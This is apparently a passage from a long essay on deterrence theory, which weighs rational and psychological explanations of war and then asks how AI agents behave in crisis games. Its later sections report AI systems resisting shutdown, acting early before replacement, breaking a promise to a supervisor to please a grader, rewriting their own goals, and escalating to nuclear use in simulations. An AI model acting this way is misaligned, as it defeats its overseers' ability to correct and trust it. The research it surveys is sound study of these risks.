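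### Telling bias from secrecy

The Iraqi case suggests that one way to distinguish bias from private information is to ask who had the missing facts. A leader could be wrong without being biased if the opponent was hiding them, but private information does not explain the mistake if the leader's own government had them on file.

Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, the Russians were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Russia therefore refused to compromise. Its confidence probably wasn't just arrogance, since most European observers shared it despite having no stake in the war. The main exception was the British, who were Japan's allies and knew more about its forces. Fearon therefore attributes the disagreement to Japanese secrecy. Japan couldn't have corrected Russia's mistake without revealing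 how it planned to win. Egypt had a similar problem in 1973, since it could hardly have shown Israel how its engineers would get through the sand wall.

Even this evidence isn't conclusive, because Europeans in 1904 may have shared a prejudice about Asian armies. The British may have been better informed, but as Japan's allies they also had reason to think well of it.

Fearon proposed a stricter test, based on the same reasoning as the dice game. If an opponent has secret knowledge about military strength and refuses to back down, a rational leader should become less confident of winning. Records of crises should then show officials saying that the other side must be stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear example. Leaders often changed their minds about whether an opponent was willing to fight, but apparently not about who would win.

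A rationalist could reply that standing firm is weak evidence of strength, because weak states bluff. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival is strong. If strong rivals always stand firm and weak ones do so 80 per cent of the time, then seeing the rival stand firm should raise that chance only to about 56 per cent, a change so small that few officials would record it.

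But bluffing should also make leaders slow to change their minds about an opponent's resolve, and they change their minds about it all the time. Perhaps they already know most of the facts about the opponent's forces and are unsure only of its resolve. In that case, hidden military strength can't be a common reason for two sides to disagree about who would win. Fearon accepted that bounded rationality might be a more important reason for such disagreements than private information. Historians could test this with Kaufmann's method, by tracing what officials wrote about their own army's chances before and after the other side refused to give way.

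If hidden information causes most wars, scholars may never predict them well. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one crisis ends in war and another doesn't is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example where A demands 0.8, a scholar who knew only what A knew could say that three in ten such crises would end in war, but couldn't say which ones. A bias would be more useful to a forecaster, because someone who knew that a government consistently overrated its army could predict that it would demand too much.

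## What newer research on leaders' psychology has found

Forecasters can use a bias only if someone has measured it before the crisis. Jervis and Lebow worked mainly from histories and looked for errors that almost any leader might make. Since about 2010, more researchers have measured how decision makers differ, using experiments, surveys of politicians and large archival collections.

Hafner-Burton, Haggard and colleagues (2017) set out the aims of this work in *The Behavioral Revolution and International Relations*. Their co-author David Lake had called for a behavioural theory of war after studying the invasion of Iraq. They point out that the Clinton and Bush administrations had much the same information about Iraq but held very different beliefs. Debs and Monteiro could answer that the attacks of 11 September changed how much American leaders trusted that information.

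Hafner-Burton and her co-authors want to keep rational models and improve them by measuring people's preferences, beliefs and ways of deciding, though they acknowledge that some scholars see a deeper challenge to the models. *A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence* had already put prospect theory's attitudes to risk into deterrence games. Newer researchers also study who has which attitudes, and what happens when people who differ have to decide together.

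These differences matter because a threat that would deter the average leader may fail against a more sceptical one. In the example of the hundred challengers, the threat failed against half of them even though their errors balanced out.

### Which signals leaders believe

Keren Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon found differences of this kind in a survey experiment with 89 current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, on how credible various signals are in a crisis. Yarhi-Milo describes the results in *Thinking Like a State* (2023), an exchange in *Foreign Affairs* with the political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato. The members' judgments varied a great deal, depending on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. So a defender may learn more from knowing that a rival is a hawk than that he was once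 a general. But the sample was small and came from one country with an unusual history of war, so the finding may not apply to leaders elsewhere.

Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) also draws on archives, using 30,000 documents and intelligence reports to study how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged Soviet intentions, and how Britain judged Nazi Germany's before the Second World War. Yarhi-Milo proposed that observers attend selectively to evidence of a rival's intentions, so that people in different positions notice different things. The documents strongly supported this idea. They gave mixed support to two alternatives, that observers infer intentions from a rival's military capabilities or from costly actions, such as the reassuring gestures that Kydd described.

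According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Yarhi-Milo found that leaders rely on vivid information, such as their own meetings with a rival, and often ignore their experts' assessments. Intelligence analysts focus on matters such as military capability. A government that gives up some tanks may therefore impress a rival's analysts but not the rival's leader.

Selective attention can be reasonable, since a president who has met a rival has evidence that the analysts lack. It becomes an error when the president gives the meeting too much weight, but historians can't easily establish this from archives because they don't know exactly how much weight the meeting deserved.

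### Soldiers and rebels

In *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam studied what more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004 had done before they took office. They found that the leaders most likely to start military disputes and wars were former rebels and people who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat. Ellis, Stam and Horowitz (2016), in *What Motivates Leaders To Go To War?*, argue more broadly that life experiences shape how much risk leaders will accept.

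A rational model can easily accommodate this finding. Suppose a leader who has seen combat puts the losses from a war at 100, and one who served without seeing combat puts them at 60. If both put *q* at 0.75, attacking is worth −20 to the first leader and 10 to the second. Both may be reasoning soundly from how much they mind the losses. But a defender who knew only the two countries' armies and borders would still fail to predict which of them would attack.

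It is harder to show that the leaders' experiences caused the wars. A former rebel often takes power in a country whose government or borders are still in dispute, and such a country might fight more wars under any leader. *Leader similarity and international conflict* compares pairs of leaders from 1946 to 2004 on 58 traits and experiences. Countries with similar leaders had fewer military disputes, even after controls for other known causes of conflict. This suggests that the effect of a leader's background may depend partly on who leads the other country, though similar countries also tend to produce similar leaders.

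### Whether groups correct their members

A leader's bias would matter less if advisers corrected it. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne ran three large experiments on biases that tend to make people more hawkish. They tested reactive devaluation, which means thinking less of an offer because an adversary made it, and people's willingness to gamble when they face a loss. They also tested the intentionality bias, a readiness to see harm as deliberate, which resembles the tendency Jervis described to see a plan behind every act.

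Groups were just as biased as individuals. Neither putting one member in charge nor giving everyone an equal say significantly reduced the biases. Diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

This is less surprising given that averaging can cancel out the ministers' individual errors but not a bias they all share. Suppose the right figure for *q* is 0.7, and five ministers estimate it at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Their average is exactly right. If wishful thinking then lowers every estimate by 0.2, the average falls to 0.5, and the ministers can't discover the mistake by comparing their estimates.

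The participants were online respondents, whereas a cabinet has staff, files and people who have handled crises before. Hafner-Burton and colleagues note that governments design institutions partly to reduce bias, for instance by having someone present the opposing view. In *No Substitute for Experience* (2017), Elizabeth Saunders studied how decisions in war are affected by the balance of experience between presidents and their advisers, which a group of strangers can't reproduce. The experiments also varied who had authority rather than how well a government checked its intelligence, so they are compatible with Schafer and Crichlow's finding that groups which handled information well got better results.

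### Politicians and the public

Critics of such experiments often object that ordinary people don't think like statesmen. Kertzer tested this objection by collecting 26 studies in which researchers ran the same experiment on ordinary people and on political elites, such as politicians, officials or officers. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz 2022) reports that the two groups' responses differed significantly in 39 of 162 comparisons. That number fell to 19, or about 12 per cent, after Kertzer allowed for the differences that so many tests would produce by chance.

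Guntermann and Lenz found that this result survived many checks, but they also found a reason for caution. After they dropped unsuitable comparisons and pooled similar ones, only 28 experimental treatments had a significant effect on the public, and only 30 had one on the elites. When a treatment affects neither group, the two look alike because neither has responded. Elites responded differently from the public to 43 per cent of the treatments that moved the public, and to 63 per cent of those that moved the elites.

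These higher figures may exaggerate the gap. Selecting treatments with a clear effect on elites favours those whose measured effect was large by chance, a selection effect much like the one in crisis data. The two groups also differed in only 23 per cent of comparisons when Guntermann and Lenz included experiments on well-established psychological biases, against 30 per cent when they left them out. So politicians may resemble the public most closely in the biases that matter to the deterrence debate. The political scientist Curtis Bram also found, in five experiments on domestic politics, that local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power.

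### The case that most states are rational

In *How States Think* (2023), Mearsheimer and Rosato argue that most states are rational most of the time. By their definition, rational leaders rely on credible theories of how international politics works. A credible theory has realistic assumptions, consistent logic and supporting evidence. A rational state must then reach its decision through vigorous and open debate. Mearsheimer and Rosato reject expected utility as a standard because they think nobody can work out the probabilities.

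They examined ten decisions that other scholars often call irrational and judged all ten rational. The ten include Germany's conduct in July 1914 and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, both of which Lebow had attributed to wishful thinking. They judged four other decisions not rational, among them the American invasion of Iraq. They argued that the case for invading rested partly on discredited theories, such as the idea that force can spread democracy, and that Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld shut down the debate.

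Debs and Monteiro had called the same invasion rational. They asked whether it was a sensible response to the danger American leaders perceived, while Mearsheimer and Rosato asked how those leaders had reached their decision. Because of this difference, *How States Think* gives limited support to rational deterrence theory, which assumes only that leaders are instrumentally rational. A cabinet could apply a respectable theory, debate it freely and still attack a rival it had good reason to leave alone.

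Reviewers objected mainly that the definition counts too much as rational. Gluck (2023), in *What Makes a State Rational?*, explains that credible theories can come from realism (which emphasises power), liberalism (cooperation and institutions) or constructivism (ideas). These cover much of what a leader might believe. The test of deliberation is also easy to pass, since ministers who agree from the start need not debate, and a leader may settle an unresolved argument alone. Gluck adds that the case studies are too brief to establish that debate was free. The one on Vietnam records that advisers met President Johnson but gives few details of what they discussed.

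Yarhi-Milo argues that debate can strengthen a bias its participants share, and that Mearsheimer and Rosato have no reliable way to tell a real debate from a staged one. The Bush administration debated Iraq, including how many troops to send, but its advisers did not consider all the possible explanations for Saddam's behaviour.

Mearsheimer and Rosato reply that psychologists haven't shown mental shortcuts at work in the most famous cases, and that people answering a survey risk nothing. Kertzer's comparison can't fully answer them, because a politician taking part in an experiment doesn't risk a war either. Archival studies such as Kaufmann's and Yarhi-Milo's answer them better but cover only a few episodes.

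### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

On 24 February 2022, Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (Driedger and Polianskii, 2023) examined what experts had forecast in the preceding months. Most had thought an all-out invasion unlikely, usually because they expected the harm to Russia to be too great: hard fighting, a difficult occupation, severe sanctions and trouble at home for President Vladimir Putin. Driedger and Polianskii had also thought an invasion unlikely, for much the same reasons.

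The forecasters were right that invading Ukraine would do Russia enormous harm, and the Russian government had plenty of information suggesting this. Driedger and Polianskii think the forecasters missed how willing Russia's leaders had become to take risks, from the war with Georgia in 2008 to the seizure of Crimea in 2014 and beyond. They think the forecasters also missed how overconfident those leaders were about this invasion. For instance, the leaders left large financial reserves in Western institutions, and Western governments promptly froze them. Officials who defected described subordinates who told the leadership whatever they thought it wanted to hear, the same pattern Lebow had found in Germany in 1914.

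But some of these mistakes were reasonable. American officials, who did not want Russia to win, also greatly overestimated its army relative to Ukraine's. Western sanctions since 2014 had largely spared Russian oil and gas. As Russian troops gathered, German leaders did not publicly threaten to cancel Nord Stream 2, a new gas pipeline from Russia. An impartial observer might have doubted that the response would be severe, as in Argentina's case in 1982.

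Not everyone who weighed Russia's potential gains and losses made the wrong forecast. Russia Matters' *Parsing the Evidence* summarises the argument of Rob Lee, an analyst who thought a ground invasion likely. He argued that Moscow had come to see Ukraine as permanently hostile and was watching it grow stronger with NATO's help, so it would probably expect to lose less by fighting now than by fighting later.

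Suppose Russia values control of Ukraine at 100 and is certain that Ukraine will resist. The table shows how a forecast changes with Russia's confidence and the value of waiting.

| | Value of invading | Value of waiting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 chance of winning, war costs 60 | 40 − 60 = −20 | 0 | No invasion |
| Russia thinks its chance is 0.8 and the cost 40 | 80 − 40 = 40 | 0 | Invasion |
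| Russia's position is getting worse | 40 − 60 = −20 | −30 | Invasion |

Better information could have stopped an overconfident Russia, but not one that found waiting unbearable. A leader who likes risk might also invade given the numbers in the top row, because invading offers a 40 per cent chance of ending up 40 better off. All three explanations fit an expected-utility framework, so Driedger and Polianskii don't blame that framework for the forecasters' errors. They found that the people who made better forecasts considered several causes and were open about what they didn't know.

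Analysts had also seen a false alarm. Lee's *Moscow's Compellence Strategy* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2022) notes that Russia had almost as many battalion groups near Ukraine in April 2021 as it did the following January. No invasion followed the April build-up, just as none had followed Egypt's preparations in the spring of 1973. The United States also tried to calm the situation. Stein (2023) quotes the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, as saying that the Geneva summit of June 2021 was partly an attempt to offer Russia a way to de-escalate. A single summit is a very limited test of whether reassurance works.

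Mearsheimer and Rosato consider Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine rational because they think Putin acted on balance-of-power reasoning that other Russian leaders shared. They cite a 2008 message in which the American ambassador called Ukrainian membership of NATO the "brightest of all redlines" for the Russian elite. Yarhi-Milo points to the televised meeting of Russia's Security Council three days before the invasion, at which every member agreed with Putin. Gluck adds that information had been withheld from many senior officials.

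The critics have the stronger evidence about how Russia decided to go to war. A message from 2008 can show that Russian officials opposed Ukrainian membership in NATO, but not that they debated a war fourteen years later. The critics know much less about why Putin wanted the war. Yarhi-Milo suggested that he was emotionally fixated on Ukraine and may have gambled because he felt he was losing it. Mearsheimer and Rosato replied that there was no evidence for either idea, and Driedger and Polianskii treat the fear of loss only as a possibility.

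Driedger published better evidence that Russia had grown more willing to take risks, but only after the invasion. Before then, no study had measured how that willingness changed from one military operation to the next, and the research available to forecasters mostly described a government that tried to avoid large wars.

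## Whether training by optimisation would produce rational deterrers

Researchers can give an AI agent the same choice thousands of times and vary one detail, which historians can't do with the decision to invade Ukraine. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, note that people already use language models, the systems behind chatbots, to negotiate for them and advise them on saving. If governments also let AI agents make or answer threats, they will need to know whether those agents behave as rational deterrence theory assumes.

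There is good reason to expect training by optimisation to produce rational deterrers. Developers train AI agents by having them attempt tasks many times and adjusting them to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent trained on simulated crises would get the practice that Friedman's billiard player has and statesmen lack. But it would learn to do well in the simulation, which may not be much like a real crisis.

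### The argument from exploitation

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system would come to act like a rational economic agent, because other agents can take advantage of one that doesn't. Suppose an agent with a port would pay one unit of money to swap it for a mine, another to swap the mine for a province, and a third to swap the province for the port. After three trades it has the port again and is three units poorer. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) examines such traps, in which an agent that knows in advance what choices it will face still pays for something it could have kept for free.

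Omohundro thought that competition removes only the weaknesses that somebody is already exploiting, but that an AI system able to modify itself would also look for weaknesses nobody had exploited yet. He expected such a system to end up acting as if it maximised expected utility and updated its beliefs by Bayes's rule. An agent like that would not have the motivated bias that Lebow described.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that no theorem establishes this. Under the one people usually cite, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Exploitation is not part of the theorem. One of the axioms, completeness, requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg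 and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar, whereas an indifferent person would then take the egg and the dollar.

An agent like this could swap the egg for the album, then the album for a chipped egg, and end up worse off. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, which doesn't require it to act against its preferences. A critic in the comments proved that an agent nobody can exploit won't have circular preferences, but the proof assumes that the agent can put a price on every swap.

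Thornley is right that an agent can avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility, but deterrence can also work on an agent that falls somewhat short of maximising it. Suppose a challenger with the base numbers has no preference between attacking and holding back whenever their values are within 10 of each other. It attacks if *q* is below 0.75 and holds back if *q* is above about 0.92. In between, it might do either, and making war slightly worse for it may not change its choice. A strong enough threat still works, but to be sure of deterring the challenger, the defender has to raise *q* above about 0.92 instead of the usual threshold of 0.83.

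### How consistent trained models are

Developers mostly train language models with graders, not with traders who try to exploit inconsistent choices, so only experiments can show how consistent the models are. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that the choices of more capable models fitted a single utility function better. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer circular preferences (a correlation of −0.67). When the tasks came from people's jobs, the correlation was only −0.25 after the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured options in a particular position.

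Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models a choice of investments with different returns and risks. The models ranked the investments consistently and rejected those that were plainly worse. All were risk-averse, though to different degrees. But reordering the options, or adding a third one not worth choosing, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. Such a change affects the decision only when the choice is close, which for a challenger means when *q* is near the threshold.

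Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and asked models to choose between each version and the same 30 alternatives. A model should choose an outcome at least as often when the outcome improves. GPT-5.4 did so across all seven versions in only 41 per cent of comparisons, or 59 per cent when it could reason before answering.

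Such reversals could be a serious problem for deterrence, because an agent that made them might attack more readily when war became costlier. But a single small dip counts as a failure. A model with an independent 91.5 per cent chance of getting each of the six steps right would pass only about 59 per cent of the time. A defender could still rely more on a large increase in the cost of war than on a small one.

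Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models the same questions repeatedly. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, they report that they could often predict the answers better by assuming that a model switched between several consistent rankings, which suggests that the inconsistencies aren't just noise. Suppose *q* is 0.9, so that attacking is worth −8, and an agent values the status quo, *S*, at 0 in 70 per cent of runs and at −20 in the rest. Someone who averaged these values would put *S* at −6 and expect the agent to hold back, but it would attack in three runs out of ten.

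A model's preferences may also have little influence on what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven models were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for an outcome the model had ranked highly only 51 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better work 77 per cent of the time. This suggests that offering an agent what it says it values may not influence its behaviour. It is weaker evidence about deterrence, which depends on what an agent chooses rather than how well it writes.

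Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, tested four small models in a game about pollution. In some scenarios, polluting had the highest payoff. Models given a role description, such as industrialist or activist, almost never reached the outcome that the payoffs favoured, even when they were shown all the payoffs. Without the descriptions, two of the models reached it in 65 to 90 per cent of cases, and the other two still didn't. An agent told to act as the guardian of a nation's honour might similarly ignore the losses a war would bring, though larger models may be less suggestible.

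*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews fifteen comparisons between models and people. The models often played closer to the theoretical solution than people did in some games and cooperated more in others. Teo suggests that the models reproduce solutions from their training texts. If so, a model that plays Chicken well may still do badly in a crisis unlike any textbook example.

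### Which human causes would remain

The critics' causes of failure differ in how much they depend on human psychology.

| Cause in human leaders | Possible counterpart in an AI agent | Could it affect a fully rational agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Fear and fatigue | Less consistent errors in long tasks | No |
| Shortage of time | Less reasoning before acting | Yes |
| Pressure at home | Pressure from the people it works for | Yes |
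| A worsening position | The same | Yes |
| Wishful thinking | Training that rewards welcome or confident answers | No |

An AI agent doesn't tire or fear for its career, at least not in the way a minister does. The nearest thing to fatigue may be a pattern that Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same tasks many times and separated the errors that recurred from those that varied between attempts. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of errors that varied. But on a given question, longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, so the models weren't simply tiring.

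Combining several attempts made the errors more consistent, and so did allowing more reasoning. A government could therefore run its agent many times and combine the answers before acting, which it can't do with a tired minister. Repeated runs wouldn't correct a mistake they all shared, just as a cabinet wouldn't correct a mistake all its members shared. A deadline could also leave less time for the reasoning that made GPT-5.4 more consistent.

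Political pressure on a leader can affect an agent's advice through the instructions the leader gives it. If a president will lose power unless he wins a war, an agent that serves him faithfully will treat *S* as very low and recommend fighting, though one that served the country might advise against it. Better reasoning won't settle whether the agent should serve the president or the country.

A worsening position gives even a perfectly rational state a reason to attack early, and an AI agent might have its own reason to act early. Omohundro argued that systems with almost any goal would resist being switched off, since a chess robot, for example, can't win games after somebody destroys it. An agent that expected its operators to replace it soon might therefore prefer a risky move now.

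Models may treat unwelcome truths in a way that resembles wishful thinking. Wang and colleagues found that all 20 models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. They estimate that a model choosing between such a question and an otherwise similar one would pick the first only about one time in seven. This somewhat resembles the behaviour of the officials who told German leaders what they wanted to hear in 1914. But the models were choosing which questions to answer, so the experiment doesn't show that they would lie to a leader who asked whether the enemy would fight.

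AI agents may also pick up human mistakes directly. Jesse Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022) considers AGIs, AI systems with broadly human-level abilities or better. Clifton warns that an AI which infers people's preferences from their behaviour may fail to correct for biases that make those people more prone to conflict than they would endorse.

### Agents that aim to please the grader

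Training rewards whatever the grader scores highly, which may not be what the government wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether models learn to aim at the grader's approval. This is hard to detect because a model that seeks the grader's approval and one that tries to serve its users behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the users want.

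The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They trained one copy of a version on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. In one test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose whether to keep the promise or break it to finish a coding task.

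| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. In tests on harmless points of coding style, later versions also sided more with the grader on average. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed much less. The trend was weaker in some tests, and safety training might have changed the result.

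An agent like this could be rational yet impossible to deter. Suppose the grader in a simulated crisis awards a point for taking the province and ignores the cost of the war. With the base numbers, the agent wins 40 per cent of the wars it fights, so even when it is certain the defender will resist, it scores 0.4 on average by attacking and 0 by holding back. Raising the cost of the war doesn't change the agent's choice, because the score leaves that cost out. A grader that heavily penalised every war could instead produce a defender that never fights, and its threats would have no credibility once its rivals found out.

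Højmark and colleagues warn that when a grader is flawed, a model that seeks its approval will aim for what looks correct. If graders can't tell a well-founded forecast of the enemy's resolve from a merely confident one, the agent will learn to sound confident.

### Why rational agents could still fight

Even if training produced agents that reasoned perfectly and wanted exactly what their governments wanted, they could still fight because of private information or commitment problems, as in Fearon's model. Clifton, who builds on that model, thinks advanced AI agents may be much better than people at overcoming both. Two AI agents might let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the two sides needed to reach a settlement, so that neither side had to reveal its military secrets.

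Clifton also gives reasons why this might not happen. Building an agent that others can inspect may take time, and a government in a close race may not want to fall behind. AI systems may become able to start a destructive war before they can prove their intentions to each other. Working out how willing a very complex system is to fight may also take too many resources.

Strategists struggled to explain why anyone would carry out a threat when doing so would leave them worse off than giving way. An agent that can change its own goals could solve this problem, an idea Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. The defender in the earlier example would lose 50 by giving up its province and 80 by fighting, so it gives way. If it rewrites its goals so that it values punishing an attacker at 40, it would lose only 40 overall by fighting, so it will resist. If it can also show the challenger its new goals,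 it may never have to fight.

But two agents that can bind themselves may make incompatible commitments. Suppose each must commit to a minimum share of a disputed territory before it learns the other's demand, and war is worth 0.4 to each. Both have trained mostly against partners that gave way. Each therefore expects the other to settle for 0.4 with a probability of 70 per cent and to insist on 0.5 otherwise. Demanding 0.5 would get 0.5 in either case. Demanding 0.6 is worth

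0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54,

so both demand 0.6. The demands add up to 1.2 times the territory, and the agents fight. Each reasoned correctly from what it had learned, and neither concealed its strength. They had simply trained with different partners from the one they met.

Clifton suggests that agents could attach a condition to their commitments, so that incompatible demands lead to another round of bargaining instead of war. This helps only if the agents include the condition before they bind themselves. Clifton also warns that more credible commitments could encourage agents to threaten more often, and so increase total losses from conflict.

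Training can also weaken the reason to avoid war. If developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, they may favour agents that accept losses to harm a rival. In the earlier example with even odds and costs of 0.1 each, the bargaining range ran from 0.4 to 0.6. But if each side cares only about how far ahead of the other it finishes, the equal costs cancel out, and an equal split is the only deal that leaves neither side worse off than war. Even slight mutual optimism would then make them fight.

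## How language models behave in deterrence and crisis experiments

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that American national security agencies have begun to use publicly available language models. Most crisis experiments therefore test these models rather than specially trained agents.

In an early experiment in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models in a war game among eight invented countries, with copies of a single model playing every country in each run. Over 14 simulated days, the countries chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models sometimes escalated suddenly. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts,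 and changes to the scenario considerably affected their choices. Developers have since replaced the models used in both studies. The studies measured how readily models escalate, which doesn't show whether one side's threats restrain the other.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) came closer to testing deterrence. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once. On every turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities.

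Payne based the two countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960 and gave each leader a personality. President Alpha was cautious and worried about his image. Premier Beta was unpredictable, with a style Payne described to the models as "intuitive with bravado". When Gemini, as Beta, wrote that it projected "an image of unpredictable bravado", it may just have been following that description. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own tendencies in both roles, so the profiles can't explain all the differences between models.

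The game also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even just announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with a more extreme one. Only the model whose action was replaced was told that it was accidental. If the chance is 10 per cent each time, a side that takes ten such actions has a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. There were three full-scale nuclear attacks. Gemini chose one deliberately, and the other two were accidents that replaced less extreme moves by GPT-5.2.

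### Why threats seldom made opponents back down

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents, who de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions that Payne could follow up. They did so even less often after actual nuclear strikes, though Payne gives the rate as 18 per cent in one place and as 4 out of 28 (14 per cent) in another.

The rules of the game may explain much of this. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions on Payne's scale. A side won by gaining enough territory, or by being ahead at the end. If one side launched a limited nuclear strike, which counts as 450, and the other did the same, neither gained much ground. If the other side instead pulled its forces back to where they started, which counts as 0, it lost ground in proportion to the full 450. Nuclear fighting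 wore down both sides' forces, but the destruction of a winner's cities did not count against it in the final result.

The cost of war (*c*) in the challenger's sum was low. With the base numbers, if *c* is 10 instead of 60, a war is worth 30 to the challenger, and even a believable threat can't deter it. Rational deterrence theory therefore predicts failures like the ones Payne observed. The models may have counted costs that the rules left out, since Claude never chose a full-scale nuclear attack and GPT-5.2 stopped short of choosing one. Without knowing how often opponents backed down after conventional moves, nobody can say whether nuclear threats made them more or less likely to back down.

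Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The models' most conciliatory choice was to return their forces to the start line, which they did 45 times, or about 7 per cent of the time. Kennedy and Khrushchev, whom the two leaders resemble, both made concessions in 1962.

But Payne had told the models in the prompts that concessions would be disastrous. In one scenario, backing down would make allies defect one after another, and in another, defeat would mean the leader's imprisonment or execution. Lebow and Stein believe these pressures drive leaders to attack. The games show that models act desperately when told their situation is desperate, but a rational player with a low value for *S* would do the same. The models also could not make binding exchanges, so a side that gave ground could not be sure of getting anything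 back.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. By Payne's account, it had the stronger nuclear forces in these games and still lost every one it played against another model. Payne presents this as a problem for theories in which the stronger state prevails, but it is consistent with rational deterrence theory, in which strength deters only if the challenger expects the defender to use it.

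Payne also cites Lebow in arguing that credibility can encourage aggression. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side considered the other highly credible, yet they were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game was over by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The results can't show how credibility affected the outcomes, because each pairing played only one game and the scenarios differed.

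### What deadlines changed

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and won six of eight when there was one. It used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and in 17 per cent of games without one.

GPT-5.2's explanations read like those of a calm leader who has run out of time. On the last turn of one game, when it was behind, it wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". A deadline makes waiting less valuable to any rational leader, as it may have done for the Argentine junta. The result can be explained without the fear that can impair human leaders in a crisis.

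However, as Payne acknowledges, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. The games without deadlines were about reputation and allies. Of the four deadline scenarios, one was about an imminent nuclear attack and another was about the overthrow of the government. In the nuclear attack scenario, Payne told the models that success required "decisive nuclear action". GPT-5.2 also faced Gemini, the weakest player overall, in five of its eight games with a deadline but only one of its four without. Against Claude, GPT-5.2 still lost all three games without a deadline and won all three with one. If deadlines and scenarios made no difference, a gap as large as the one between GPT-5.2's no wins in four games and six wins in eight would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time.

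Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, isolated the effect of knowing when a game will end. Two copies of a model chose in each period whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended at the first attack. From best to worst, an agent's possible outcomes were attacking while the other did nothing, peace, both attacking, and doing nothing while the other attacked. In the baseline version, the agents did not know how long the game would last. In the other three versions, they were told that there were exactly ten periods, played with a third agent, or could send each other messages. Games in every version stopped after ten periods at most. Each of four models played 20 games of each version, for a total of 320. The table gives the share that ended in war.

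| Model | Baseline | Third agent | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

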